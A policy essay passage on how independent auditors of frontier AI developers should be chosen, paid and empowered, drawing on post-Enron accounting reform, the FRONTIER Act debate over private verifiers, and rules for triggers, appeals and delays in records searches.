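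### Audit after Enron

Until 2002 the American accounting profession wrote its own auditing standards, and audit firms reviewed one another's work. That changed after the energy company Enron collapsed. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and, in Koivula and Tlaie's account, ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The SEC appoints the board's five members. The board registers the firms that audit listed companies, writes their standards, inspects their work and can fine or bar them. The Act also moved responsibility for hiring the auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors, and it banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

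In 2003 the new board adopted most of the profession's existing standards as a temporary measure, so the threshold for doubting a document hardly changed at first. Auditors still decided for themselves whether they had reason to doubt one. But a public inspector could now open an audit file and ask why the auditor had accepted a strange invoice.

This would work well for AI. A checker who has the logs open can decide in minutes whether a gap needs explaining, while an official would need days to catch up. The official can review a sample of the checker's decisions afterwards. The sample should include decisions not to look further, because a checker who wants to keep a client is more likely to ignore a trigger than to invent one.

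A public overseer must also be independent, which has become harder to arrange in the United States. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that two Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, will significantly erode neutral oversight by federal agencies. *Loper Bright* ended judges' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies.

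Politics could also affect the choice of checkers. Eastland reports that Trump administration officials had distrusted the best-suited evaluators because of their supposed ideology, and that David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". If a law left the choice entirely to officials, they might exclude competent evaluators for political reasons. Congress could reduce this risk by writing the qualifications for evaluators into the statute.

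### The dispute over private verifiers

In 2023 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's summary, the government would set the objectives and licensed private regulators would compete to find the best way to meet them. The independent verification organisations in the FRONTIER Act are a related idea.

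Fathom, a nonprofit that developed and promotes the IVO model, argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law. It praises the bill for setting one public standard, adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, without fixing a single test in law. Competing verifiers could improve their methods, and the government could revoke the licence of one whose work failed in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation adds that a market would attract former AI company engineers, insurance veterans and experts from government safety institutes. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that the government should not simply fund its own testers because the tests don't exist yet.

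This is a good argument for letting verifiers choose their methods, but a much weaker one for letting them choose when to look beyond the file. A verifier can notice that 40 test runs are missing, and ask for the logs, without a new science of evaluation.

The policy analyst Keller Scholl raises the main objection in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, which compares IVOs to the credit rating agencies before 2008. Banks packaged loans into securities and paid an agency to rate them. If one agency would not give the top rating, AAA, the bank could go to a more lenient one. The government had certified the agencies, as it would license IVOs. But a strict agency lost business at once, while any penalty for an inaccurate rating would come years later and would not threaten the agency's survival.

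Scholl also doubts that customers would demand strict verifiers. Unlike the buyer of a building, who does not want it to burn down, the buyer of an AI service bears only part of the risk and might prefer a developer whose verifier interferes little. In Scholl's reading, Fathom's proposal also omits the power to penalise a developer, which Hadfield and Clark's proposal gives to private regulators, so a Fathom verifier could only withdraw its certificate and would lose its own income by doing so.

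The comparison with rating agencies is strong on who pays the reviewer and who chooses it, but weaker on access. Rating agencies generally did not verify the loan data that banks gave them, so they reviewed the file on its face. An IVO under the FRONTIER Act would have routine access to a developer's records. However, it could still decide not to use that access, and the threat of losing its licence matters only if somebody discovers the failure.

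The obvious remedy is to stop developers from choosing their own checkers. The Federation of American Scientists wants a federal clearinghouse to accredit auditors and assign them to audits, with companies that opt in paying fees. Koivula and Tlaie would have developers pay about 0.05% of their AI capital spending into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. They estimate that a top company would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million, similar to the audit fees of large listed companies. Assessors would also rotate after a set period.

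Scholl argues that assigning verifiers at random would destroy the competition that is supposed to make them better. That is true of a pure lottery, but a regulator could recheck some of each verifier's work and give fewer assignments to those that missed errors. Verifiers would then compete to find problems.

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants the government to do the checking. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, he argued on 17 November that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. Under his American AI Security Act, introduced a week earlier, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a powerful model before release, along with information about its training and safety tests. The agency would not need a trigger to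 begin its review, and would have 30 days, with one possible extension of 30 more, to look for dangerous cyber, chemical, biological and radiological capabilities.

The small number of frontier developers is a reason to prefer Gottheimer's approach. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a different proposal, notes that with roughly five frontier companies, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a private system built from scratch. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, warns that the private market in the FRONTIER Act will take years to develop.

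But the institute warns that if developers may release a model once the government misses its deadline, the check depends on the agency having enough staff to finish on time. Gottheimer's bill would allow such releases. Government testers may also tell the public less than private ones. The administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*.

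Even some companies want the law to require outside checks. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act's mandatory audits, though not the whole bill. The main disagreement is therefore over who should do the checking and how independent of the companies they should be.

### When public bodies should do the checking

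Other industries have divided this work in different ways. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing systems, nearly all American, for civil aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, financial securities, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors.

Public bodies tended to be more involved when the information was sensitive, a company's claims were costly to verify, the risks were uncertain, the possible harm to outsiders was large or the market was concentrated. In aviation, public bodies help design the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies assess only the auditors.

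Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Where the stakes are lower, they would give the work to whoever can do it most efficiently. Private firms under public oversight could audit a company's governance and security, and run tests that need only a model's ordinary inputs and outputs. A large jurisdiction such as the US or EU might need hundreds of public staff.

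The study describes how these industries divide the work but does not measure which division catches the most errors, and nine cases would be too few to show that. The four factors can still help divide the work for a particular search. Transcripts of a biology test are sensitive, and a mistake about them could kill outsiders, so a public body should at least help to judge them. A list of which conversations passed through a filter is far less sensitive, and a private auditor could check it cheaply.

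An independent checker can also fail because it has the wrong task. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. An assessment is therefore effective only if it covers the serious risks and its findings have consequences.

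### Dividing up the threshold

Legislators should decide whether checkers have routine access, who pays them and what happens to a developer that refuses, because these decisions involve weighing companies' interests against other people's lives, and voters can remove legislators from office. The security firm Trail of Bits (2023) similarly argued that legislatures, rule-making bodies and regulators should set acceptable levels of risk through a democratic process.

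Legislators shouldn't try to write every trigger, because they could not keep the list up to date. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* sensibly proposes that the statute first require an assessment and that regulators then develop the criteria for an adequate one. The paper also proposes banning confidentiality agreements that keep an assessor's findings from regulators.

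A regulator is the best choice to set the triggers and the standard of evidence that each further step requires. It sees files from several developers, so it can learn how often a warning sign appears in sound files as well as bad ones, which a single developer or checker usually cannot do. It can also change a rule without waiting for a new law if the rule produces too many false alarms.

For the missing test runs, a statute might give the checker access to test records, and a standards body might require developers to number every run in order and never reuse a number. The regulator could then make any unexplained gap of more than 5% of runs a trigger for reading all the logs of that test. Suppose the checker sees 200 results but run numbers up to 240. The gap is about 17%, so the checker asks for the other 40 logs. The developer chooses the secure room where the checker reads them. If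 the two disagree over whether a crash report counts as an explanation, somebody else has to decide.

### Who decides that a threshold has been met

The developer should not decide whether the checker may look further, because it would refuse if it had hidden something and would see no need if it had overlooked something. Anthropic's rule on redacted reports partly avoids this problem by letting any one of several people or bodies trigger the review, but all of them belong to the company's own governance.

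The checker alone should decide when to look at records beyond the certified file, as an auditor does. If it is wrong, the developer loses some staff time. A checker that the developer pays should also have to write down each possible trigger it found and how it responded, so that an overseer can find the ones it ignored.

A mistake can do much more harm when the checker wants interviews across the company, new tests on an unreleased model or access to the weights, and the checker may have become attached to its own theory. Someone who works for neither side should therefore decide these requests. A regulator could do this where the law provides for one. Under a private contract, the parties could name a technically competent arbitrator in advance and give that person five days to rule. The checker would have to state what it suspects, what it wants to see and why a milder step would not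 be enough.

### Appeals, and whether the search waits

A developer can contest a decision only if it knows the reasons. Tech Policy Press argues that when the government makes a determination about a model, it should give the developer a written explanation of the evidence, the reasoning and the standard applied, with narrow redactions for national security, and should let the developer appeal to another authority. A developer facing a search needs a similar explanation and right of appeal, although the checker should be able to withhold the name of an employee who reported a problem.

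According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a developer that loses its hearing over an order restricting a model can go to the federal district court in Washington, then to the appeals court there. That procedure does not cover an IVO's decision to examine something. If a developer refused access and an attorney general sued, the search would have to wait for the court, though the risk of a daily penalty would discourage weak objections.

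In the EU, a developer could ask the courts to annul a Commission decision demanding access, but the search would normally go ahead, because under the EU treaties a lawsuit does not suspend the decision unless a judge orders it. Competition law has a useful exception for documents that a company claims during an inspection are confidential legal advice. If officials disagree, they can put a copy in a sealed envelope, which stays closed until the company has had a chance to go to court.

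How long a search can reasonably be delayed depends on how much of its benefit would be lost by waiting. In the earlier example, a records check after a warning sign had an expected benefit of about $47 million. If the harm it could prevent is spread evenly over a year, each week of delay reduces that benefit by about $0.9 million. A two-week appeal would reduce it by about $1.8 million, which is tolerable if the checker wants something as valuable as the model's weights. A six-month lawsuit would reduce it by about $24 million and defeat much of the purpose of the search.

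The checker should therefore not have to wait for ordinary records. It can read them on the developer's premises during the appeal, and a developer that wins will have lost little. The checker should have to wait for weights, trade secrets and private messages, but only for a short fixed period, and the developer should have to preserve them from the moment the checker asks. If the model is not yet on the market, its release could be delayed as well. Appealing would then hold up the developer's own release, so it would have less reason to appeal just to gain time.

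If a developer wins its appeal after the checker has read the records, the checker should return or destroy its copies. A regulator should not be able to use the records to fine the developer, because checkers would then have little reason to respect the limits. But if the records show that the model's weapons filter does not work, the regulator should still be able to order the developer to fix it. The people at risk should not lose their protection because the checker made a mistake.
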